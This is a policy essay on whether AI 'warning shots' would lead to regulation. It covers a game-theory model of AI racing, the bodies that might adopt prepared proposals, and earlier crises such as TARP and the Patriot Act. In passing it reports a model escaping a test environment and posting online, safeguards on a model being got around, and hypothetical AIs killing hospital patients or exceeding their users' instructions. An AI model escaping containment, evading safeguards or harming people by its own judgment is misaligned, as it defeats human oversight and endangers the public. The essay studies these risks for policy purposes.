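Even a real AI disaster may not be recognized as one in time to shape the legislation that follows. If someone uses AI to attack a hospital or a bank, the staff will see a very capable hacker, and people will ask how the hacker became so capable only later. By then, legislators may have passed a law about network security that doesn't address AI.

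Finally, the trigger could draw attention to the wrong issue. The first big AI scandal could be a fake video that crashes the stock market, and politicians would then regulate fake videos. If the first shock is mass layoffs, they will consult unions and employers rather than people who have spent years on AI safety. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most because that is when politicians form their positions, and compares the result to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

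The claim about near-misses now looks too strong. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and still drew demands for answers from a congressional subcommittee and fifteen state attorneys general. But Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 blog post, lists earlier events that should have had the same effect and didn't:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had automated 80–90% of the work in several successful operations.
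- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.

The blog's explanation is that the July incident made a better story and the AI companies themselves told the public it mattered. The Mexican break-in did far more harm, but the details came from lesser-known security firms. This is one writer's guess from a handful of cases, and a footnote adds that OpenAI's model did something new by finding and using a previously unknown software flaw. Still, if the guess is right, the companies have a lot of influence over which events become warning shots, and they also have the most to lose from a strict response.

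Leicht suggests investing in ways to quickly identify whether AI was involved in a crime or disaster, and building alliances with unions and other groups before an unexpected issue makes those groups powerful. Both seem to require fewer resources than most readiness work. In the blackout example, cutting the investigation from seven weeks to three days might matter more than spending another year improving a draft treaty.

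Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion from a bleaker starting point in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and might do nothing alarming. The AI that does cause a visible disaster will probably be much weaker and clumsier than the one they fear, so a company could say that the answer is smarter AI. They also note that governments did not respond to COVID-19 by banning research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

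An event can trigger a policy without supporting it very well, if the right people are ready to use the event. After the September 11 attacks, for example, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so and the attacks gave them an excuse. This is encouraging for readiness work, but also worrying, because people may have harmful policies ready too.

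### Elmore's objection

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to waiting for warning shots. She thinks it is wrong for people trying to prevent disasters to hope for one. Her practical objection is that an event alarms people only if they already have a view of the world in which it matters, and giving them that view takes the slow persuasion that those waiting for a disaster hope to skip.

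Elmore imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. The deaths would be reported one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators identified the AI as the cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some people would start arguing about whether such patients should be kept alive at all.

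Elmore's own warning shot was ChatGPT. A talking computer surprised many people, but they carried on with their lives. Elmore, who already knew a fair amount about language and computing, concluded that AI smarter than people would arrive within a lifetime, quit a job in another field and soon founded PauseAI US. ChatGPT affected people so differently because of what they believed beforehand.

This seems to conflict with MIRI's requirement that an event be unexpected, since a blackout will surprise fewer people if campaigners have spent years warning about AI blackouts. The two ideas are compatible if campaigners teach the general explanation instead of predicting particular disasters, so that the public can understand an event it didn't expect. Elmore recommends this approach, partly because people who hear one scenario tend to mistake it for the entire danger.

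One reply to Elmore is that people can hope for windows of opportunity instead of disasters, and that expecting such windows changes what they should do. A group might keep finished proposals in reserve, avoid statements that would damage its credibility today, and build relationships instead of pressing for immediate change. Elmore agreed with these suggestions but thought they would work only if other people did the persuading. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that if the reaction to an event could easily go either way, a little preparation might make a big difference.

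Another reply is that accidents are useful mainly to engineers. Investigators study each plane crash in detail, and flying becomes safer without a large change in public awareness. AI could become safer in the same way if developers could explain its failures as well as investigators explain crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't, and that companies mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare.

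Elmore's argument is convincing against people who do nothing until a disaster arrives, but much weaker against those who do readiness work in the meantime. However, an organisation that writes drafts but relies entirely on a future catastrophe to persuade people is still making the mistake Elmore describes.

### A race that disaster does not slow

All these arguments assume that enough fear of AI would make people slow down. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026; first posted December 2025) presents a mathematical model in which such fear does not make them slow down.

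Two rivals, such as the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human intellectual work. One becomes the leader by deploying first, and the other becomes the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it turns out to be safe.
- π is the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
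- D is the cost of a disaster to each rival if it is not safe.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.

The payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both rivals suffer the disaster, whoever caused it, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines. When a rival compares leading with following, it subtracts one line from the other and the disaster disappears:

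leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Suppose V is $4 trillion, D is $20 trillion and I is $1 trillion. Deployment has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gains nothing. The leader then expects to lose $1.8 trillion and the follower $4 trillion. Deploying has a large expected loss, but it is still $2.2 trillion better than letting the other side deploy. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both governments that a disaster would be twice as bad. The leader's expected loss rises to $5.8 trillion and the follower's to $8 trillion. The difference is still $2.2 trillion, so they race as before.

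In this example, leading is better than following whenever AGI is worth more than 1.25 trillion, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only above 6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the disaster raises the upper limit to 11.25 trillion but leaves the lower limit unchanged, so the region grows and actors are no more cautious about racing.

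The result is worse if each rival trusts itself more. Suppose each thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and the other's with only 70%. The advantage of leading becomes

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

which is 4.2 trillion before the warning shot and 6.2 trillion after it. The more a government fears the disaster, the more it wants to be the one in control, so the warning shot speeds up the race. Several founders of AI companies have given much the same reason for building AI themselves.

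The algebra is right, but it depends on a few assumptions, and the conclusion changes a lot if they fail.

The most important assumption is that somebody is about to deploy. The model compares leading with following and never considers both sides waiting. If both wait, each gets nothing, which is better than the 1.8 trillion loss the leader expects, so neither has a reason to break the truce as long as it trusts the other to keep it. The cost of disaster, D, matters again here, because if it were only 2 trillion, the leader could expect to gain 1.8 trillion and would be tempted to break the truce. A warning shot that raised the expected cost from 2 to 20 trillion would remove the temptation. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation can become stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that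 their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. So the disagreement is largely about whether the United States and China could still believe each other's promises to wait, which is the problem verification is supposed to solve.

Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but it might instead be evidence of how likely one is. That likelihood affects the advantage of leading, and π does not cancel out, because only safe AGI brings a prize. If an event persuaded both sides that the chance of safety was 20% instead of 80%, the advantage of leading would fall from 2.2 trillion to minus 0.2 trillion, and both would stop racing. An AI that resisted its developers' best efforts to control it might therefore slow the race more than a deadlier accident with an obvious fix.

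Another assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower kept 40% of the prize, leading would be worse than following by 0.36 trillion. Disaster must also cost both sides the same, because a penalty that falls only on the leader would not cancel out. Tan says that adding more rivals would not change the basic result.

The August slowdown at OpenAI is some evidence against the model, since a company in a fierce race delayed its largest planned training run. But the delay lasted only weeks, and the model is about the final decision to deploy AGI, when a company would have far more to gain.

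Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. A developer could have to deposit a large sum before deploying, and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Or the rivals could agree in advance to share the gains. In Tan's model, a deposit of twice D would remove the suicide region entirely, but Tan admits that nobody could pay that much if D is the cost of global ruin, and treats the figure as a direction to move in rather than an amount to reach. Both proposals would need a detailed text ready before the event, so the model gives some support to drafting such agreements now rather than waiting for a warning shot.

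Verification alone would help only for a while. Each side could work carefully as long as it could see that the other was years from AGI. But once one side saw that its rival was nearly finished, it might rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Tan therefore wants inspections to be paired with a deal to share the gains, so a government using a warning shot to win inspections should ask for the deal at the same time.

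## Who would take up the prepared work

Prepared work has to reach someone with the power to act on it, such as an official who can sign an inspection deal or a legislator who can introduce a bill. The possible adopters can decide such different things that the small nonprofit with the draft law on training runs would need several documents rather than one.

| Adopter | Form it can use | Who usually brings it | What it can decide alone |
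|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators and their staff | A two-page memo, then bill text | Colleagues, lobbyists and experts the staff already know | Introduce a bill or question an agency; a committee chair can call a hearing |
| Agencies with existing legal powers | A draft order, its legal basis and a test for lifting it | Agency lawyers, the White House, companies with information | Issue the order within days, if the law allows it |
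| AI security institutes | A tested evaluation or monitoring tool | Outside researchers and AI companies | Test the models they can get and advise; they usually can't block a release |
| Diplomats | Draft treaty text, or a procedure for a hotline | Other governments and technical experts | Open talks within their instructions |
| AI companies | Working code, tested on a large model | Their own staff | Almost anything about their own models, nothing about a rival's |

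### Congress

Staff do much of the work on a bill in the US Congress, and its Office of Legislative Counsel turns their work into statutory language. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy (CAIP), guessed in 2025 that the average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Someone with that little time can read a memo or forward a three-page bill, but won't extract a bill from a fifty-page report. Attention has grown since then, but by one advocate's count only 39 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. Of these, 18 were Republicans and 21 were Democrats.

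Writing the bill also exposes problems that a research paper can avoid. Congressional offices often asked CAIP which department would run the new office in its model law. CAIP learned, partly by asking employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the institute had no regulatory role and did not want one. It concluded that the Commerce Department would have to create a new regulator.

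Industry uses the same short formats. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lobbyists who got plenty of time with lawmakers and staff by explaining the technology with slides and briefing papers. Both lawmakers and lobbyists cited the lack of progress on regulation as a sign that the lobbying had worked.

### Agencies with existing powers

An agency can act much faster than Congress if it already has a suitable law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

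Anthropic responded by switching off both models for its customers. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the order came after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, a weakness Anthropic considered simple and no worse than those in other public models. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

One department did all this by itself. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency reviewed the order, and that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee none was required to. Six days after the order, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, raised questions about this use of a 2018 law. A letter from Congress has no power to cancel an order, though it can embarrass the department that issued it.

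In an earlier memo, the Institute for Law & AI had ranked export controls among the most promising existing powers over advanced AI. It explained that software can be export-controlled, and that showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The memo's format suits an agency because it covers powers one by one and marks some as "shovel-ready". But the memo isn't evidence that Commerce used it, because the department's own lawyers could have had the same idea.

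The memo also acknowledges that existing powers can't create a complete licensing system for AI, and that export rules generally don't reach software a developer has already published for anyone to use. Another of its leading candidates, the Defense Production Act, was due to expire in September 2025, so anyone relying on the memo would first have to check what Congress has done since. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that the export rules cover what Commerce did to Anthropic, partly because Commerce has previously held that making access to technology possible doesn't by itself count as releasing it.

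The Commerce Department evidently found a way to restrict a model without much help, but it was less clear what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), the latter a former adviser to a commerce secretary, object to the process's unknown standards and contested legal authority. They suspect that passing it depended as much on good relations with the government as on safety. If they are right, the most useful thing an outsider could give the department is a written test that specifies what a company must fix and when the order ends.

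### AI security institutes

That test would probably have to come from a government body that knows how to examine models. In the United States this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe as the government's deepest source of AI expertise. An institute like this needs tools that already work, because a paper proposing a test for dangerous biological abilities would leave its staff with months of building and checking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that nobody can produce standards and test procedures at the last minute. They are most concerned about open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove after release. If CAISI can't assess such a model, security agencies could easily persuade the president that a ban is the only option.

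An institute usually has more expertise than authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, and a tool that cut evaluation time from six weeks to one might do more for safety than a stricter rule.

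Chatham House proposes giving the institutes a formal role in a crisis, with staff placed close to political leaders. It also suggests that allied countries' institutes form joint rapid-response teams, because they already test models together and have agreements with the companies. A researcher whose tool one institute has adopted could then reach several governments through that institute.

### Diplomats

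Diplomats can do very little alone, but they can prepare ways for governments to talk in a crisis. Chatham House recommends private channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, because large international meetings move too slowly for an emergency. It also notes that international bodies can use their own crisis procedures without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its procedures to a market crash caused by AI.

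A nonprofit can offer a foreign ministry something smaller than a treaty, such as a written procedure for an AI hotline. The procedure would cover which incidents justify a call, who answers, how the two sides rule out a faked voice, and what happens if nobody picks up.

The Option Space, a newsletter that reviewed past disasters, identifies five conditions that must be in place before an event for it to produce international action: capable institutions, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political incentives, and a ready-made solution. Readiness work directly supplies only the last, though better forensic methods would help establish the cause.

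### AI companies

Companies have the most freedom to act, and safety policies such as OpenAI's already name the people who decide. An outsider's method has to reach those people through employees who understand it, and it helps a great deal if the company can install the method instead of rebuilding it. More than a year after Anthropic published a promising technique for blocking dangerous requests, one advocate complained that nobody had turned it into a library that other developers could use. Small safety teams at several companies may each be writing their own version.

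No company can commit its competitors to slowing down, and a joint agreement to do so might break antitrust law. The Institute for Law & AI identified the Defense Production Act as a possible solution, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. In principle, such an agreement could cover a pause or a shared limit on how quickly training runs grow. Companies seem interested, since OpenAI has recently lobbied on antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors.

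Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, worries that in a crisis these adopters would be discussing their plans for the first time. The paper proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file what they would do in given scenarios, so that someone can find gaps and conflicts beforehand. The registry would also show the nonprofit who intends to do what, and therefore whom to call.

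### The first month

In a playbook for warning shots, a group of AI safety advocates asks organisations to settle in advance what they will do in the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. The group leaves each organisation to decide beforehand who will write the public explanation, who will brief policymakers, which respected outsiders will back it up, what single policy it will ask for, which bad responses it will argue against, and which foreign counterparts it will contact.

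Suppose the nonprofit applies the playbook to the blackout described earlier, in which a criminal gang's AI agent cuts off power to three million people. To test the playbook fairly, suppose also that investigators discover the agent's role on the second day instead of in the seventh week.

In the first 72 hours, the nonprofit publishes one page explaining that the agent went beyond its criminal users' instructions, and that other companies' agents could do the same. Its director calls the two committee staffers who already have the draft law. A retired grid engineer and a well-known computer scientist take calls from reporters, as they agreed to do months ago. They all ask for a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous training run, and explain why defensive AI for power companies, however useful, would not have stopped the developer from releasing such an agent.

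In the first week, the staffers want to know who measures the danger and how a company can appeal, so the draft has to specify both. Company lobbyists present their slides, and power companies ask for money to protect the grid. By now the Commerce Department may have issued its own order, as it did with Mythos. If so, the nonprofit has to decide whether to keep pushing its bill or offer Commerce a standard for lifting the order.

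In the first month, a member introduces the bill, a committee holds a hearing, and CAISI says whether its tests could support the new power. Congress very probably hasn't voted by then. The Mythos order lasted only 18 days, so a group with only bill text ready could miss an agency's entire response, which might begin and end before the hearing.

If investigators take seven weeks, as in the original example, the month covered by the playbook will end before anyone can honestly blame AI. The best request in the first 72 hours would then be only that AI companies and the power company preserve their records. The nonprofit could restart the playbook's timeline when the findings come out.

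The playbook calls for speed because it claims that news coverage largely determines within 48 to 72 hours whether people see an event as one bad model or as a general problem with AI development. It attributes this to communications research by Shanto Iyengar and Robert Entman, but their best-known work sets no such deadline. Iyengar showed people television news in experiments and found that stories about individual cases tended to make viewers blame individuals, while stories about wider conditions made them more likely to blame society or government. Entman studied how interpretations spread from the White House through other elites and the media to the public, and how rivals sometimes challenge them. Their research supports preparing an explanation and getting prominent people to repeat it, but the 48-to-72-hour figure looks like a guess.

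The response to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, suggests that officials, at least, can change their minds for much longer. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the administration first showed interest in a crackdown, settled for voluntary reviews in early June, banned foreign access less than two weeks later, and lifted the ban at the end of the month.

But narrow interpretations can also last. The head of a French think tank who briefs European officials found that Mythos made them more interested in cybersecurity but not in other dangers, and that some still asked whether it was just hype. The head also admits that the think tank tried to use the moment but was too slow. Leicht points out that serious discussion of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 began only years into the pandemic, when there was little interest left in new rules. People can revise their view of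 an event long after it happens, but by then they may have stopped paying attention. That is a better reason for speed than the 72-hour claim.

### Research or advocacy

People in AI safety disagree about why so few of their proposals get anywhere. Green-Lowe blames a shortage of people to draft, brief and lobby, and listed eleven "orphaned" policies that somebody had proposed and nobody was promoting. They include:

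- a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits with the rest of humanity, which researchers proposed in 2020 without writing the clause that a company would add to its charter
- an antitrust waiver for talks on safety standards, for which nobody had written the letter that an official would sign
- a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which at least 30 countries had called for, apparently without any of them drafting the treaty
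- compulsory insurance for AI developers

Green-Lowe estimated that US work on AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The French think tank's head would like a ratio closer to one to one. Both have a financial interest in the question, because Green-Lowe was trying to raise money to keep CAIP open and the think tank does the kind of work its head wants donors to fund.

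The size of the industry's lobby is a large part of their case. gabsherm gives the usual figure of "more than 3,500" AI lobbyists, which matches a count by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation. Their paper, *Generative Influence*, found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. Most of them also lobby on other subjects, and their clients include Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Comparing 3,570 with 56 advocates exaggerates the gap, because the first number includes anyone who reported such lobbying once and the second measures full-time work.

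Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* gives a similar number, but it counts lobbying reports rather than people. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted more than 3,500 reports that mentioned AI in 2025, on behalf of 774 organisations.

The industry still has an advantage after these corrections. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client, and 82% of them involved companies or their trade groups. The other 18% include unions and universities as well as advocacy groups. Fortune (2026) reports that six technology companies together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts Washington lobbyists' 2025 income from AI work at almost $130 million.

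More recent totals are less certain. A watchdog group said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) added up the companies' own filings and got $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting rules, since Nvidia used a tax definition of lobbying and the other two used the definition in lobbying law. This makes the companies' figures hard to compare, but it is a weaker explanation for the $1.7 million gap. Not all of this money is spent opposing regulation, since Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a law on frontier models.

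The opposing view is that the proposals aren't detailed enough for anyone to use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that produces this kind of analysis, notes that whether a rule is enforceable depends on the definitions of terms such as "critical safety incident", and that officials were still arguing over the equivalent term four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. Some proposals may also not deserve to be taken up. One reader of Green-Lowe's eleven proposals considered only four clearly good, one of them not urgent, but stressed that these were quick reactions from someone outside the policy profession. Bad research mostly wastes time, but promoting a bad policy can do lasting harm or turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

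Green-Lowe's own list supports much of this objection. CAIP wanted developers to carry insurance, but never satisfactorily worked out how much, with what deductible, or who would pay if the insurer went bankrupt. Most of the other orphans have similar gaps. They need someone to choose the numbers, name the responsible official and write the text. This work falls between research and lobbying, and when a reader asked, Green-Lowe knew of no organisation that specialised in it.

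More drafting would help some proposals more than others. MIRI's agreement already has fifteen articles, but no government supports it, so finding one official willing to discuss it would probably help more than another year of work on the wording. The insurance proposal still needs somebody to fill in the amounts, and then a sympathetic senator could introduce it.

### When an organisation closes

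CAIP both drafted legislation and lobbied for it, and it closed in 2025, about a year before Mythos. It planned to prepare legislation, talk to people about it and wait for a crisis. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to act immediately, with little hope that Congress would. By a former employee's count, the group held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers, and persuaded three offices to change bills they were drafting.

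Green-Lowe's last appeal for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) gave donors 30 days and warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* lists what the staff rushed to finish in their last normal week, including an estimate of what CAIP's model law would cost government and industry. Congressional offices would probably want this figure, but the people who could have presented it were leaving just as it was ready.

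CAIP's documents survived, and the former employee compiled a package of internal papers for any successor and offered to make introductions. But the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still revising a bill as ambitious as CAIP's. A successor could read the model law in an afternoon, but would find it harder to learn which staffers had been friendly, what each office had objected to, and why the bill put the new regulator in one department rather than another. It would also have to earn those staffers' trust, and many of them may have changed jobs.

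These accounts come from people who worked at CAIP, and the former employee concedes that nobody knows how much difference the group made. Its closure mattered little if the group had little effect. Lack of money was the immediate cause of the closure, but the former employee also describes hiring too fast, people in unsuitable jobs, and disagreements over direction that contributed to two founding members leaving early. Those departures meant that CAIP lost some of its knowledge before the funding ran out.

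Governments lose people and institutions too. gabsherm notes that official advisory bodies on AI and cybersecurity have gone dormant or closed, one of them partway through an investigation. A nonprofit that had spent three years building relationships at such a body would have to start again at another institution.

Some of this loss is easy to prevent. An organisation can make sure at least two people know each contact, record every objection and the reason for every choice in a draft, and give a copy to a group with steadier funding. Keeping people available is harder. According to a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, the Defense Production Act lets departments train a reserve of outside experts who would take government posts in an emergency. AI researchers could volunteer for it, but no reserve units were active at the time of the memo, after decades of underfunding and poor management.

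## What happened to prepared proposals in other fields' crises

CAIP closed before the crisis it was waiting for, but people who do readiness work can cite earlier crises in which the method seems to have worked. gabsherm argues that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people determine the content of crisis legislation "almost entirely". The post's American examples are the 2008 bank rescue, the Patriot Act and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Chatham House adds an international one, the Kigali Amendment on greenhouse gases.

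Something useful existed beforehand in all four cases, but it was usually less finished than these accounts suggest, and the people who adopted it changed it considerably.

### The 2008 bank rescue

In gabsherm's account, the US Treasury drafted a three-page proposal months before the crisis, and Congress built the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) largely around it. Swagel (2009), a Treasury official at the time, remembers two separate documents. In March and April 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, Swagel and a colleague wrote a memo on what the government could do if things got worse. It went through more than a dozen versions, suggested a fund of $500 billion, and set out four options:

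- buy the bad mortgage assets that banks were holding
- insure those assets
- buy stakes in the banks themselves
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee

The Treasury sent the three-page bill to Congress months later, on 20 September (Davis Polk, *US Treasury Proposal Regarding Troubled Assets*, 2008), five days after Lehman Brothers failed. So only a list of options existed in advance, not a text that Congress could pass.

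The Treasury had no chance to build support in Congress beforehand. Swagel thought it unimaginable that legislators would approve such a fund while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason and Norton, three other insiders, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that officials feared a failed request might set off the collapse they were trying to prevent. For reasons like this, some readiness work has to stay private, so critics can't find its faults in advance.

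Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wanted to buy bad assets and disliked the idea of the government owning banks, so he asked Congress for money to buy "mortgage-related assets". His bill would also have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Congress added three layers of oversight. The House rejected the revised bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the stock market fell almost 9% that day. An amended version became law on 3 October.

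The final law defined troubled assets much more broadly. *TARP Implementation*, a report on the programme, notes that the original proposal covered only mortgage-related assets. The new wording also let the secretary buy any other financial instrument if he judged, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, that the purchase was necessary for financial stability. Swagel maintains that even the three-page version would have allowed the Treasury to buy shares in mortgage lenders, but the broader definition removed any doubt.

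The Treasury soon needed that clause, because it never bought the assets it had asked Congress to pay for. It had more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities to price, and advisers told Jester and colleagues that even small test auctions would probably have to wait until December. The banks couldn't wait that long. Treasury staff had already worked on a plan for the government to match private investment in banks, but by October there was hardly any private investment to match. They wrote new terms in the four days from 9 to 13 October. By late January the government had put $194 billion into 317 institutions.

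The memo probably helped, because it got officials thinking about buying stakes in banks months before they had to. But a polished plan for buying mortgage assets, the option Paulson preferred, would have prepared the Treasury for the wrong policy. Broad legal wording and an alternative that officials had already considered turned out to be more useful than a detailed plan.

The improvised part also worked fairly well. After the government announced the investments and a guarantee on bank debt, a standard measure of banks' reluctance to lend to each other fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to 1, which was still twice its level before Lehman failed. People who know a subject well can sometimes improvise a decent policy in a weekend, which lowers the value of preparing one in advance.

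### The Patriot Act

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At least one part of it had been proposed years earlier. In May 1995, a month after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joe Lieberman proposed emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases and a legal definition of domestic terrorism. The Senate set the proposal aside, mostly on party lines. In the Congressional Record's *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001), Senator Patrick Leahy notes that the new bill contained a very similar definition. He also recalls that John Ashcroft and Orrin Hatch had opposed the idea in 1995. By 2001, Ashcroft was attorney general and was pressing Congress to act quickly, and Hatch was one of the bill's sponsors.

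This is good evidence for keeping a rejected proposal alive. The same idea failed after one terrorist attack and succeeded after a much larger one, with support from people who had earlier voted against it.

The Act as a whole was not a finished bill before the attacks, however. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act* traces it to a Justice Department draft, which Congress substantially changed and enlarged. Ashcroft delivered the administration's proposals on 19 September, and Leahy, whose staff had started work within days of the attacks, presented others at the same meeting. It is hard to establish how much of the department's draft predated the attacks, but officials had only eight days, so they very probably reused existing ideas. Some of those ideas were already law for other purposes. For example, a Justice Department paper also titled *The USA PATRIOT Act* explains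 that investigators could already get "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, in cases such as drug offences.

Leahy used the opening too. On 10 September he complained in the Senate that legislation to help crime victims was moving too slowly. A month later, substantial parts of his victims' bill were in the anti-terrorism package, including changes to a compensation fund that had little to do with catching terrorists. A hate crimes bill Leahy also wanted was left out after the administration asked to postpone that debate. Both bills already existed and had the same powerful supporter, so the administration's objection explains why only the victims' measures were included.

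Congress moved fast by skipping steps. Senate leaders bypassed the committee that would normally have revised the bill, and the Senate passed it on 11 October with one vote against. IEEE Spectrum's *Bush and Congress Converge on Antiterrorist Legislation* reports that House leaders replaced their own bill at the last minute with a near copy of the Senate's, and the House passed it 337 to 79. The final votes were 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005).

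Some supporters of the Act were uneasy, including Leahy, who said he had accepted several of the administration's proposals despite misgivings, for the sake of national unity. Congress gave a number of the surveillance powers an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service (2005) quotes the 9/11 Commission's later view that a "full and informed debate" on the Act would be healthy. An emergency AI law could easily include an expiry date as a precaution, though it would suit a temporary power better than a halt that has to last.

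### The Solarium Commission

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to develop a national strategy against cyberattacks. Four of its members were sitting legislators. In March 2020 it published a report with more than 80 recommendations, including a national law requiring companies to report cyberattacks. That December, the public learned that hackers had entered US government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. gabsherm says the Act drew heavily on the Commission's work and that the government carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations within about five years.

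That is an impressive record, but the crisis contributed less to it than gabsherm suggests. Congress had put many of the recommendations, including one to create a national cyber director, into its annual defence bill, which both chambers passed a few days before the SolarWinds hack became public. The reporting law took another 15 months, during which the attack on Colonial Pipeline gave legislators a further reason to act.

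The legislators on the Commission could add its proposals to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. An AI group with a modest, well-drafted measure might do better to find a legislator who will sponsor it in the next defence bill than to wait for a disaster.

The Act also shows that a new law may change little at first. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, but it leaves an agency to decide exactly which companies and attacks it covers, which led to the four-year argument over definitions.

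### The Kigali Amendment

Chatham House's model of an "off-the-shelf" agreement is the Kigali Amendment. It added the refrigerants called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted the American-led draft later that year. The final amendment's main purpose is to slow global warming, although Chatham House also credits it with speeding up protection of the ozone layer. HFCs do very little harm to ozone, and manufacturers adopted them to replace chemicals that damaged it.

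More importantly, governments reached the deal without a sudden crisis, after arguing about the proposals for seven years within an existing treaty. Rich countries had to start cutting HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries had until 2024 to stop increasing their use, while India, Pakistan and several Gulf states had until 2028. Kigali illustrates Kingdon's softening well, but it is poor evidence that a government in an emergency will sign a finished text.

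### Plans for the wrong event

Britain had a plan for a pandemic before COVID-19, but the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that pandemic influenza was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19.

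UK officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, and it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. Measured by uptake, this preparation was very successful. But ministers imposed the lockdown itself under a public health law from 1984, and the prepared bill could not make up for a strategy that had assumed a different disease.

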